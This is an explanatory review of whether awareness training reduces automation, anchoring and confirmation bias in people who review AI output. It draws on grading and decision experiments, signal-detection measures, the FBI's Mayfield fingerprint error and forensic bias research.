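# Does awareness training make human reviewers of AI output less biased?

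## What counts as bias in someone reviewing AI output?

In human review of AI output, a person accepts, corrects or rejects what an AI system produces before anyone uses it. Doctors review AI readings of scans, caseworkers review risk scores, and teachers review machine-given grades. Reviewers are known to let through errors they could have caught. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) pointed out in a paper on human oversight that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. A common remedy is to teach reviewers about this weakness. Forensic science, which had a related problem with errors by fingerprint and DNA examiners, relied more on procedures that control what examiners see and when. Comparing the two approaches requires some agreement on what reviewer bias is and how to measure it.

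*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers were asked to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were right. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2, but the mark shown was always 5. About half the teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest were told that an AI system had. They all had to notice that the 5 did not match the list and enter the mark the work deserved.

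### The biases in the grading task

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it failed to flag, without enough checking. A teacher who approves the AI's mark of 5 when the script plainly shows four right answers makes an error of commission. An error of omission requires a tool that raises alerts. For example, the school's system might also flag doubtful scripts for a second look but leave this one unflagged, and the teacher never opens it. Some definitions fit only one of these cases. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which fits the approved 5 better than the unopened script.

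Both errors turned up in an older flight-simulation study for NASA. Skitka, in *Automation*, had 80 students respond to 100 cockpit events, and gave half of them a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. On six events the aid gave no alert, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Skitka had told them beforehand that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. Afterwards, they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. They underestimated the aid and still followed it into errors that the gauges would have exposed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the general point that trust is an attitude while reliance is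 behavior, and that a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to reliance.

Anchoring, the pull of a first number or answer on a later judgment, can occur without AI. For example, a teacher may see that a suggested mark of 5 is too low but raise it only to 6 or 7. In a study by Goulas and colleagues, teachers whose student deserved an 8 missed the fair mark by about 1.4 points on average when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and by about 1.6 when it was labelled as an AI's. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds put the difference at 0.30 points. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Most of the error on the undermarked work appeared under either label, and only a few tenths of a point look like automation bias. It is hard to say how much of the rest is anchoring, because the study had no group that graded without a suggested mark, and teachers may also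 have been reluctant to overrule a colleague.

Confirmation bias means seeking and interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes. Once a teacher finds the 5 plausible, the one wrong answer starts to look serious and the four right ones weak. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, describe how the AI's output acts as an anchor for physicians and induces confirmation bias towards that output. The belief can also be the reviewer's own. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, defines confirmation bias as the clinician's tendency to favor the AI's conclusion when it matches their first assessment and to dismiss it when it does not. This version leads reviewers to reject right output as well as accept wrong output.

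Contextual bias occurs when a judgment is influenced by information that should have no bearing on it. If the teacher lets the 5 stand because this student usually gets fives, the student's old marks have influenced the new one. People can disagree about which information should count, though. Several teachers in the Greek experiment objected that an AI grader cannot consider illness, missed lessons or a hard home life, and they clearly thought such facts belonged in a grade. An exam board that wanted the mark to reflect only the script would hide those facts from its graders.

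### Random error and reasonable trust

Each of these biases pushes judgments in a predictable direction, unlike random error. If the fair mark is 8 and teachers' marks scatter evenly around it, some students gain and others lose, but the average over many teachers is right. If the marks cluster between 5 and 8, the average is too low however many teachers are included. The main measure in the grading experiment, the absolute distance from the fair mark, includes both scatter and bias. Goulas and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, giving distances above and below the fair mark opposite signs, and the result held.

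Reasonable trust in a good tool is harder to separate from bias. Skitka's aided students made errors on the trap events but still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards the AI's advice raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person and can lower it when the person is more accurate. Raees and Papangelis want a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person can tell right advice from wrong. They argue that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well but is merely complying. The stricter standard seems right for reviewers, because a reviewer who accepts everything only adds delay. Failing to meet it is not always bias, however. Accepting a wrong output is a sign of bias when evidence against it was available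 and the reviewer did not look or discounted it. The teachers had that evidence in the list in front of them, but a caseworker who sees only a risk score does not.

### Two remedies

Awareness training means telling or teaching people about a bias so they guard against it. The simplest form is a one-line warning, such as the message about AI error that non-experts read before a simulated medical task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. A course explains in more detail how the bias arises. In practice with feedback, reviewers work through cases with planted errors and then learn which errors they missed. Practice may also make people better at the task itself, so if their reviews improved, that would not show that awareness was the cause.

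A procedural control is a rule or design that changes what reviewers see, when they see it or what they must record, regardless of what they know about bias. A school could hide the AI's mark until the teacher has entered one. This is called judgment-first review, and Schlicker and colleagues used it with half of their physicians. The school could also hide the student's name and earlier marks, or require a written reason for every mark the teacher approves. A rough test for classifying a remedy is whether it would still work on a reviewer who had forgotten everything about bias. An on-screen reminder to watch for errors would not, so it counts as training even though it is part of the interface.

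### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. The simplest measures are the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts and the share of correct outputs that a reviewer rejects. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a reviewer who accepts a wrong output may have followed the AI or may have been about to make the same mistake alone, and these rates don't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers collect the reviewer's answer both before and after the AI's output appears.

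When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of the shift is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

A teacher who would have given an 8, sees the AI's 5 and settles on 7 has given the advice a weight of (7 − 8) / (5 − 8), or one third. A weight of zero means the teacher ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. A negative weight means they moved away from it, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, treats as a sign of distrust. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the two are close. A teacher who sees a 5 and moves from 5.1 to 5.2 has a weight of −1, the same as one who sees a 5 and moves from 8 to 11.

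Experiments on advice-taking typically report a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, so people favor their own first answer. But the mean can mislead, because it is 0.3 both when everyone moves three tenths of the way toward the advice and when three people in ten adopt the advice outright while the other seven ignore it.

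The reasonable weight depends on how good the advice is. If people average the two numbers according to how precise they think each one is, then by the algebra in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a weight of $w$ implies that they consider the advice $w/(1-w)$ times as precise as their own estimate. The teacher with a weight of one third treats the AI's mark as half as precise as their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* considers a weight of 0.5 generally rational for well-meant, independent advice. In the grading task, the list of right answers determines the correct mark, so any positive weight on a mistaken 5 is too much. The weight of advice measures influence, and only a comparison with the truth can show whether that influence was a bias.

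### Discrimination and threshold

For the many review decisions that amount to accepting or rejecting an output, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory. This framework from the psychology of perception separates two things that an error count combines. Discrimination, written $d'$, is how well the reviewer tells wrong output from right. The threshold, written $c$, is how much doubt the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. Discrimination depends on the screen as well as the reviewer, because even a perfectly alert reviewer cannot detect cues that are missing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the cues to an error are accessible from whether the overseer can detect them.

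Let $H$ be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and $F$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.05) \approx -1.645$. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

A $d'$ of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong output at the same rate. A positive $c$ here means the reviewer is reluctant to reject output. The sign of $c$ depends on which response the researcher counts. *Beyond AI advice* counts acceptances, so a negative $c$ in that paper means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

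Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. A reviewer checks all 100, hears a warning about automation bias, and then checks another 100 like them. Suppose also that rejecting a wrong output yields the right answer and rejecting a right one yields an error. This is always true for yes-or-no questions but only roughly true in grading, where a teacher can reject a wrong grade of 5, enter a 6, and still be wrong.

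| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 80 | 4 | 12 |
| Total errors | 14 | 18 |
| $H$ | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| $F$ | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| $d'$ | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| $c$ | 0.82 | 0.26 |

Over-reliance fell from 50% to 30%, but the reviewer made four more errors than before. A study that measured only over-reliance would report a success. Discrimination hardly changed. The two columns differ in $d'$ by 0.08, which is less than the shift from catching one more or one fewer of the 20 wrong outputs. The reviewer's threshold changed, making them readier to reject everything, and because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, the extra needless rejections outnumbered the extra catches. Without any review there would have been 20 errors, so the reviewer prevented six errors per hundred cases before the warning and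 only two after it. If discrimination had improved, the reviewer might have accepted 6 wrong outputs and still rejected only 4 right ones, for a total of 10 errors and a $d'$ of about 2.17.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule for where the threshold should be. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the reviewer should reject an output only when the evidence is at least four times (80/20) as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. In the usual version of the model, with two normal curves of equal spread, that puts the best $c$ at $\ln 4 / d'$, or about 0.84. The reviewer's $c$ before the warning was 0.82. Hardly any other threshold would do better for someone with these stakes and this ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, even though accepting half of all wrong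 outputs looks like a bad case of automation bias.

Whether the warning helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Warned reviewers accepted four fewer wrong outputs but rejected eight more right ones, so the warning helps if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a needless rejection. That could easily be true when reviewers are checking scans for tumors, but it is unlikely when they are checking text for misplaced commas.

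Thresholds do shift this way in real data. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. The threshold for declaring a theme present fell by 0.19 with a plain recommendation and by 0.34 with an explained one, although neither overall accuracy nor $d'$ differed detectably between the groups. Participants who knew more about the task showed better discrimination but were no less prone to the shift.

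### How far people follow AI guidance

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, measured reliance in 295 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Every face came with a prediction, attributed to an AI for some participants and to humans for others. Half the predictions were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones.

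Some of that agreement is coincidence. A person who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 40 of the 80 faces, however accurate their own judgment, because the guidance was right on half of them. The participants agreed with it on 47.6, so it influenced them, though they followed it far more often when it was right. Their accuracy was 66%, not significantly different from the 67% found in earlier research without guidance, because the good and bad advice roughly canceled out.

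Labelling the guidance as AI made no significant difference to how often people followed it. People with AI guidance agreed with it on an average of 48.4 faces, and people with human guidance on 46.9, so the experiment shows reliance on advice more clearly than it shows automation bias. However, among people who received AI guidance, those with warmer attitudes to AI had lower $d'$, while trust in other people had no such relation to $d'$ in the group with human guidance. This result is a correlation, and participants completed the attitude questionnaire after the task.

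Pearson and colleagues report a mean $c$ of −0.28. Their definitions suggest that this measures a lean towards following the guidance, although they read it as a lean towards answering "real." They count a hit when a person is correct and the guidance was right, and a false alarm when a person is incorrect and the guidance was wrong. In both cases the person has agreed with the guidance. Putting the average counts into the formulas gives a $d'$ of about 0.87 and a $c$ of about −0.26, close to the published 0.90 and −0.28. If so, participants followed the guidance too readily, because it was wrong half the time, although they had no way of knowing that in advance.

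Participants also misjudged how much they relied on the guidance. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on 49.7 of the 80 faces on average, although always following it would have meant agreeing on all 80. Those who said they had read it but not used it agreed on 43.5, more than the 40 expected if they had ignored it.

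## What did forensic science learn about experts who know they can be biased?

Fingerprint examiners were reviewing computer output long before today's AI. A computer searches a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene, and an examiner decides whether any of them came from the same finger. In 2004 this process led the FBI to arrest an innocent lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. Psychologists later found that irrelevant information could change forensic experts' conclusions, and many concluded that knowing about bias does little to prevent it. There is fairly good evidence that experts can be biased, but much weaker evidence that teaching them about bias fails to reduce it.

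### The Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI's examiners handled it.

Terry Green, a fingerprint supervisor at the FBI, marked seven points on the image where a ridge ends or splits in two. A computer compared the pattern with databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. Its search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates, each with a similarity score. The fourth-ranked candidate's print had about ten points in similar positions to those in the crime-scene print, with the same numbers of ridges between them. Green concluded that both prints came from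 the same finger and stopped working through the list. The list gave no names, so he learned that the print was Mayfield's only when he looked up the record afterwards. It had been on file since Mayfield was arrested as a teenager.

The crime-scene print came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints were not in the database. Every candidate on the list was wrong, so the right response was to reject all 20.

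The Inspector General's experts had Daoud's prints, so they could check which of Green's points were real. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green had changed the type or position of five of his original seven points, each time to fit Mayfield better. Four of those five had been right the first time. He had also added five points that matched nothing on Daoud's finger, which raised the total from ten to fifteen. FBI policy required a supervisor's written approval for any identification based on fewer than 12 points, so the added points may have removed the need for that approval.

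Green also relied on much smaller details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, but discounted those that did not fit. The whole upper left of the crime-scene print did not match Mayfield's. Green explained that area as a separate touch, although the ridges flowed consistently across the gap.

Mayfield's print happened to share ten points in sequence with the blurred one, while anecdotal reports of lookalike prints from different people had described at most eight or nine. Any examiner would have had good reason to take his print seriously, whether or not they had studied bias. Green's error was to then use Mayfield's clear print to interpret the blurred one and count his interpretation as evidence that the two matched. This is confirmation bias, and the Inspector General called it circular reasoning.

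The FBI required a second examiner to verify every identification. The verifier, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, knew that a colleague had already declared a match, and he agreed. The unit chief also agreed, though he had not completed his own examination and later said that the upper left of the print had worried him from the start. Two other examiners took an informal look and noticed differences, but neither had time to finish.

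On April 13 the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why, the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident." By then they knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. One examiner later admitted that the laboratory might have reexamined the match more skeptically if the suspect had been someone without those characteristics. This is contextual bias, but it can explain only why the laboratory failed to withdraw the identification, because the examiners knew neither fact when they made it.

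The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19 a court-appointed expert, whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected, also attributed the print to him. That same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print was Daoud's, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

The profession already knew about this kind of error. The Inspector General quoted a handbook in which the fingerprint expert David Ashbaugh warned that examining a clear inked print first could make an examiner see nonexistent details in an unclear one. The standard method also required examiners to analyze the crime-scene print before comparing it with anything. But Green told investigators that when he reached the comparison, he ignored his earlier marks and examined the print again. No FBI rule prevented this or required him to write down his first reading, and his seven original points survived only because he had to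 enter them into the computer. The Inspector General recommended that examiners document what they see before the comparison, an idea that later became central to sequential unmasking. He also recommended that the laboratory adopt blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

### What the computer and the verifier contributed

Several of the international experts whom the FBI consulted blamed overconfidence in the search system. The Inspector General disagreed, for good reasons. The examiners knew that many searches end without an identification, and Green had searched at least seven other prints from the same investigation without declaring a match. The computer had also offered a list of candidates instead of a single answer. Green chose the fourth-ranked candidate over three that the computer considered more similar, which is hard to describe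 as deference to a machine. (Other researchers have since shuffled the order of such lists to see whether rank influences examiners.)

The computer search contributed to the error by making the decision harder. A search of millions of prints finds the true source if it is in the database, but it also finds the closest wrong prints, which are the most likely to fool an examiner. One of the FBI's outside experts had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints of mistaken identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 such errors, and all but one involved candidates from a computer search. His count fits the idea that these searches turn up convincing wrong matches, but it cannot show how often they lead to errors because it leaves out the searches that went well.

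The search made examiners worse at telling matches from non-matches, while a warning to trust the computer less would mainly have changed how much similarity they required before declaring a match. The same problem arises with any AI system whose mistakes look much like its correct output.

It is harder to settle whether knowing the first conclusion biased the verifier. He declined an interview, and the FBI had not required him to record his reasoning. The Inspector General found no compelling evidence of such a bias, and gave weight to the fact that the court-appointed expert had made the same mistake without any pressure to support a colleague. That is better evidence against deference than against expectation, because an examiner who expects a match may find one even if he is willing to contradict a colleague. The court-appointed expert also knew what the FBI had concluded, since he later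 described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification."

Courts have begun to take this risk seriously. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a 2024 ruling in Multnomah County, Oregon. The judge excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had verified the first examiner's conclusions, because the second examiner had known what the first concluded.

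### Experiments with misleading context

Fingerprint examiners often receive information they don't need for their task. According to Dror, more than 40% of requests for a fingerprint examination mention the suspect's criminal history. Researchers have tested whether such information affects conclusions by giving experts the same prints with different accounts of the case.

Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) used the Mayfield error as the story in an experiment. They showed each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in real casework, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Jarrett (2006), in *…And how fingerprint experts are biased by context*, reports that the five had 85 years of combined experience and had made their original judgments five years earlier. Most of them now contradicted their own identifications.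 But five people judging one pair each is a very small sample, and nobody re-examined the pairs without the story. The story was also unusually strong. A sensible person would give some weight to a famous investigation that really had shown a pair did not match, although an examiner's job is to report what the prints show.

In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) used more ordinary context. Six experts each re-examined eight pairs of fingerprints from their own past cases, and half the pairs came with misleading information, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed. The experts changed 17% of their earlier judgments on those pairs. PsyBlog's *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions* reports that two-thirds of the experts in the study were inconsistent with their own past decisions at least once.

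Writers on forensic bias often repeat the 17% figure, but it comes from only four changed judgments out of 24. Even if all 24 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 37%. Some changes would also have happened without any misleading story, because fingerprint comparison is not perfectly repeatable. A second examiner agrees with a first examiner's identification about 87% of the time. The study is good evidence that experts can reverse themselves, but it gives only a rough idea of how often context is the reason.

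The Open University's *CSI*, a commentary on this research, makes similar complaints. Some studies had very small samples, some lacked a control group, and some never measured accuracy. It also points out that a biased judgment can be correct. If a suspect did leave the print, hearing about a confession will push the examiner towards the truth. The examiner has still made a different kind of mistake, because the court will hear the confession twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint evidence.

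The number of studies makes up for some of their weaknesses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, that found an influence of confirmation bias. The count is little evidence of how large the effect is, and null results may have gone unpublished, but the whole effect is unlikely to be a fluke of fingerprint work or of one research group. The review also found that context matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, which fits the Mayfield case, where the misread details were blurred.

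### Does expertise protect?

Practitioners have often dismissed bias experiments because many tested untrained students on difficult forensic evidence. Pena, in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience, and Stimulus Material*, describes this objection as a reason laboratories have been slow to adopt reforms. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, addressed it by testing both novice and expert examiners.

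The objection has some force, because experts are much better at the task. In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dusting for Fingerprints*, experts matched just over 92% of prints to the right person and wrongly matched 0.68% to an innocent person whose print was highly similar. Those rates give a $d'$ of about 3.9, far above any in the studies of AI advice described earlier. But that research measured skill at comparing prints, and a skilled examiner could still be swayed by a story about the case when a print is hard to read.

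In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave fingerprint specialists and untrained people prints to verify, some with biasing context. The untrained people tended to give the wrong answer when the context suggested it. Specialists who saw biasing context reached fewer definite conclusions than specialists who did not, and made fewer errors.

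This result fits poorly with simple accounts of expert bias, because the context changed what the specialists reported mostly by making them more cautious. Whether that caution helps depends on the consequences of an inconclusive result. A laboratory that reports "inconclusive" too often contributes to fewer wrongful convictions, but it also loses evidence that could have cleared or convicted someone.

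Curley and colleagues tested face recognition ability instead of professional training. They showed 195 people short videos of someone walking down a corridor and asked whether a given face belonged to that person. Before some decisions, participants read a statement that the face did or did not match, and they believed the statement came from someone with exceptional face recognition. When the person was in the video, a statement that the face matched made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. Participants who scored higher on a standard test of face memory were no less affected by the statements. But only one of the 195 scored high enough to count as exceptional, so the study is weak evidence about real specialists.

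Dror goes further and argues that expertise can increase bias. Experts work efficiently because they have learned what to expect and where to look, but those expectations also determine what they overlook. The argument is plausible, and the Mayfield case can illustrate it. But the specialists in the verification experiment did better than the novices, so experience does not always make judgments worse.

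### What examiners believe about their own bias

In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017), Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. Most believed they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower. Many accepted that bias affected other forensic fields but not their own, or other examiners but not themselves. Fewer than half supported blind testing, which withholds potentially biasing information from examiners.

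This last pattern is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Any one examiner who claims to be less biased than colleagues may be right, but most examiners cannot be less biased than the typical examiner, so some must be wrong about themselves. The survey cannot show which ones, and because it measured beliefs, it cannot show whether examiners who admitted to bias made better judgments than those who denied it.

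Dror has collected such beliefs into a list of fallacies. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model*, apply the list to psychologists and psychiatrists who assess people for the courts. It contains six beliefs:

- only unethical people are biased
- only incompetent people are biased
- experts are immune
- technology protects against bias
- other people are biased but I am not
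- willpower can overcome bias

The first two beliefs confuse cognitive bias with misconduct or poor skill, so anyone who holds them will take a warning about bias as an insult. A course could correct that misunderstanding fairly easily, which might make examiners more willing to accept blind testing. But awareness training usually depends on the belief in willpower, because it asks people to notice a bias and then resist it. If Dror is right that resisting does not work, an examiner could finish a course with accurate beliefs about bias and still make judgments as biased as before.

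Zappala, Reed and colleagues (2018), in *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better*, tried to change one of these beliefs. They surveyed 80 forensic mental health professionals and found both a bias blind spot and strong support for introspection as a way of reducing bias. They then tested an intervention meant to make the professionals rely less on introspection, and it had no effect. Tests of teaching experts about bias are unusual in forensic research, but this one was small. With two equal groups of 40, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a brief intervention. The study also examined the professionals' beliefs about bias, not the quality of their assessments.

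### Why knowing may not be enough

Psychologists have offered several explanations for why someone could know about a bias and still fail to correct it.

The first explanation comes from *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (Pronin and Kugler, 2007), which found that people judge other people's bias largely by what those people do, but judge their own by examining their thoughts. An examiner who does this remembers trying to be accurate and concludes that the judgment was fair. Green, for example, would have remembered looking carefully at the ridges. But introspection can't reveal how a known print influenced the reading of a blurred one.

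Forensic work makes this problem worse because examiners rarely find out whether they were right. DiCiro and Sreenivasan write that evaluators often get no corrective feedback after their initial training. Without a record of their errors, people can rely on little except introspection. A hospital or school that uses AI could give its reviewers this feedback by planting errors in the output they check.

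Pronin and Kugler's experiments are good evidence for the account of the blind spot but weaker evidence that education is useless, because in one of them, people who had learned about the limits of introspection stopped rating themselves as less biased than others. This conflicts with the null result among forensic professionals, and it is unclear whether experts are harder to persuade or the later study was too small to detect a change. Neither study shows whether people who admit to being biased then judge more accurately.

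A second explanation is that self-correction requires several steps. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, Wilson and Brekke (1994) argued that to undo an unwanted influence on a judgment, a person must be aware of the influence, be motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over the response to correct it. If any step fails, the judgment stays biased or the correction goes wrong.

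The Mayfield case shows how demanding this is. Green would first have had to notice that Mayfield's print was shaping how he saw the other one. Wanting to correct for this was probably the easiest part. He might have guessed the direction of the influence, since it could only favor a match, but to know its size he would have had to work out how many of his fifteen points were false. The Inspector General's experts had Daoud's prints, so they could tell that five of the points had no counterpart on the true finger. Finally, Green would have had to look at the blurred ridges again without seeing what Mayfield's print had suggested. As a hypothetical illustration, an examiner with an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps would have about a 41% chance of completing all four.

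Awareness training helps most with the first two steps. People can learn from it that an influence exists and become motivated to correct for it, but they seldom learn how large the influence is in a particular case, so they may correct too little or too much. An examiner who overcorrects will dismiss real matches. A written record made before the comparison helps examiners judge the size of the influence, since it shows which features they saw independently. Wilson and Brekke's account organizes the problem well, but it is a theoretical analysis drawn from many earlier studies and does not estimate how often trained experts fail at each step.

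Research on anchoring provides more direct evidence. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) ran experiments in which people paid attention to an arbitrary number and then estimated an unrelated quantity. The estimates leaned towards the number, even when participants had been warned about the effect. Because the task was so simple, this gives some reason to doubt that warnings will work on harder ones. However, the participants couldn't check their answers, whereas a teacher with an answer key or a doctor with the scan on the screen can respond to a warning by looking at the evidence again.

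Instructions to ignore a machine's answer have also failed to remove its influence. Curley and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair came with an invented face recognition result of "same," "different" or "unresolved." The researchers asked participants to disregard these results, but the results still influenced their answers, although the instruction may have reduced the effect. Of the experiments mentioned here, this one is closest to the review of AI output.

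Dror makes the stronger claim that trying to minimize bias can increase it. He attributes this to ironic and rebound effects, which psychologists have found in research on thought suppression. People who try not to think about something have to keep checking that they are not thinking about it, and the checking can bring the thought back. An examiner who tries hard to forget a suspect's confession might therefore keep it in mind. Dror supports the claim with a citation, not an experiment on forensic judgments. Also, a sensible course would teach examiners to recheck evidence, not to suppress thoughts. The possibility is worth testing, but it is not yet a good reason to avoid telling examiners about bias.

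### Does the evidence show that awareness fails?

DiCiro and Sreenivasan conclude that self-awareness alone is not enough and that experts need structured, external strategies. They mention that even Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who identified many cognitive biases, acknowledged that he was not immune. Few people would dispute that knowing about bias gives incomplete protection, but neither the surveys nor the context experiments can be used to determine whether it gives any.

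Surveys show what examiners believe about their own bias, and experiments show that context can change their judgments. To learn what training does, researchers would have to compare examiners who had received it with similar examiners who had not. The usual argument that awareness would do no good lacks this comparison and rests only on the findings that experts are biased and that they think they are not. But if most examiners deny their own bias, those in the context experiments probably lacked the awareness that a course is meant to provide, so their errors don't show whether it would have helped.

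The same problem limits what we can learn from the Mayfield case. A handbook had warned of the error and experienced examiners still made it, so having a warning somewhere in the profession was not enough to prevent it. But we can't tell from the case how the same examiners would have done after a month of practice on lookalike prints with feedback on their mistakes, or after a reminder on the day.

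No published trial seems to have randomly assigned forensic examiners to bias training or no training and then compared how far misleading context moved their judgments. The study of 80 mental health professionals comes closest, but it measured their beliefs. Research on face comparison training did measure accuracy, with discouraging results. A review of 12 published studies by White and colleagues, cited by Curley and colleagues, found that the training given to people who compare faces in police and border work did not improve accuracy overall relative to control groups, and that accuracy fell in half of the studies. But that training was meant to improve skill at comparing faces, so the results are weak evidence about whether people can be taught to ignore irrelevant context.

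A proper trial would need far more data than the early experiments had. If misleading context changes 17% of untrained examiners' judgments and training would halve that, researchers would need about 240 judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The 17% figure came from 24 judgments. The trial would need even more than 240 per group if each examiner contributed several. Researchers would also have to include cases where the context was correct and measure how often the examiners were right, because otherwise they could mistake a general reluctance to declare matches for better judgment.

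## Do warnings and AI courses stop reviewers from accepting wrong output?

Researchers who study AI advice have run trials in which they warn or teach some people about AI error, give others no such preparation, and count how often each group accepts wrong output. Forensic science lacks trials of this kind. Both short warnings and longer courses have had mixed results. In one experiment, a short warning cut the acceptance of wrong output by almost half, but it barely changed acceptance when the same researchers repeated the test. Most participants in these trials were students or online volunteers, not people who review AI output for a living.

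### Warnings before a simple medical task

Vicente and Matute report the three most informative experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease in images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which color was more common. After some practice, participants classified 60 images, each with a recommendation from a supposed AI displayed above it. The recommendation was wrong for ten images, all with the same mix of colors (40% dark cells and 60% light ones in the first experiment). Anyone who compared the recommendation with the image could see the mistake. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

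In the first experiment, 175 university students read one of three introductions. One group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and the third was told nothing about its accuracy. On the images where the AI was wrong, the error rate was 13% in the "20% wrong" group, 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the uninformed group. Vicente and Matute had expected roughly this order, but the only statistically significant difference between groups was that the "20% wrong" group did better than the uninformed group on the last five of the ten wrong recommendations.

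The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the wording matters. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" contain the same information, and the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be chance. Vicente and Matute still recommend that developers highlight the error rate. The earlier studies they cite conflict on whether wording matters. Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that it changed how people used an automated aid. Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings, though either figure made people less willing to accept an AI's recommendations than no figure at all.

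More surprisingly, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but still followed wrong recommendations most often. The true rate was about 17%. After the task, uninformed students estimated it at 22%, those who had read "20% wrong" at 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" at 35%. As with the students in Skitka's flight simulator, knowing roughly how often the tool failed did not prevent mistakes. Reviewers who know the error rate still have to work out which outputs are wrong.

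The warning may have kept students checking the AI's recommendations. Students who had not read an accuracy figure followed wrong recommendations more often in the second half of the assisted task than in the first, perhaps because the AI had been right so many times by then. Those who had read one stayed about as cautious as at the start.

The second experiment tested a general warning on 198 people recruited online. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Warned participants followed about 17% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 30% for unwarned participants. The overall difference between the groups was significant. Afterwards, 93% of warned participants and 82% of unwarned participants said they had noticed the AI making errors.

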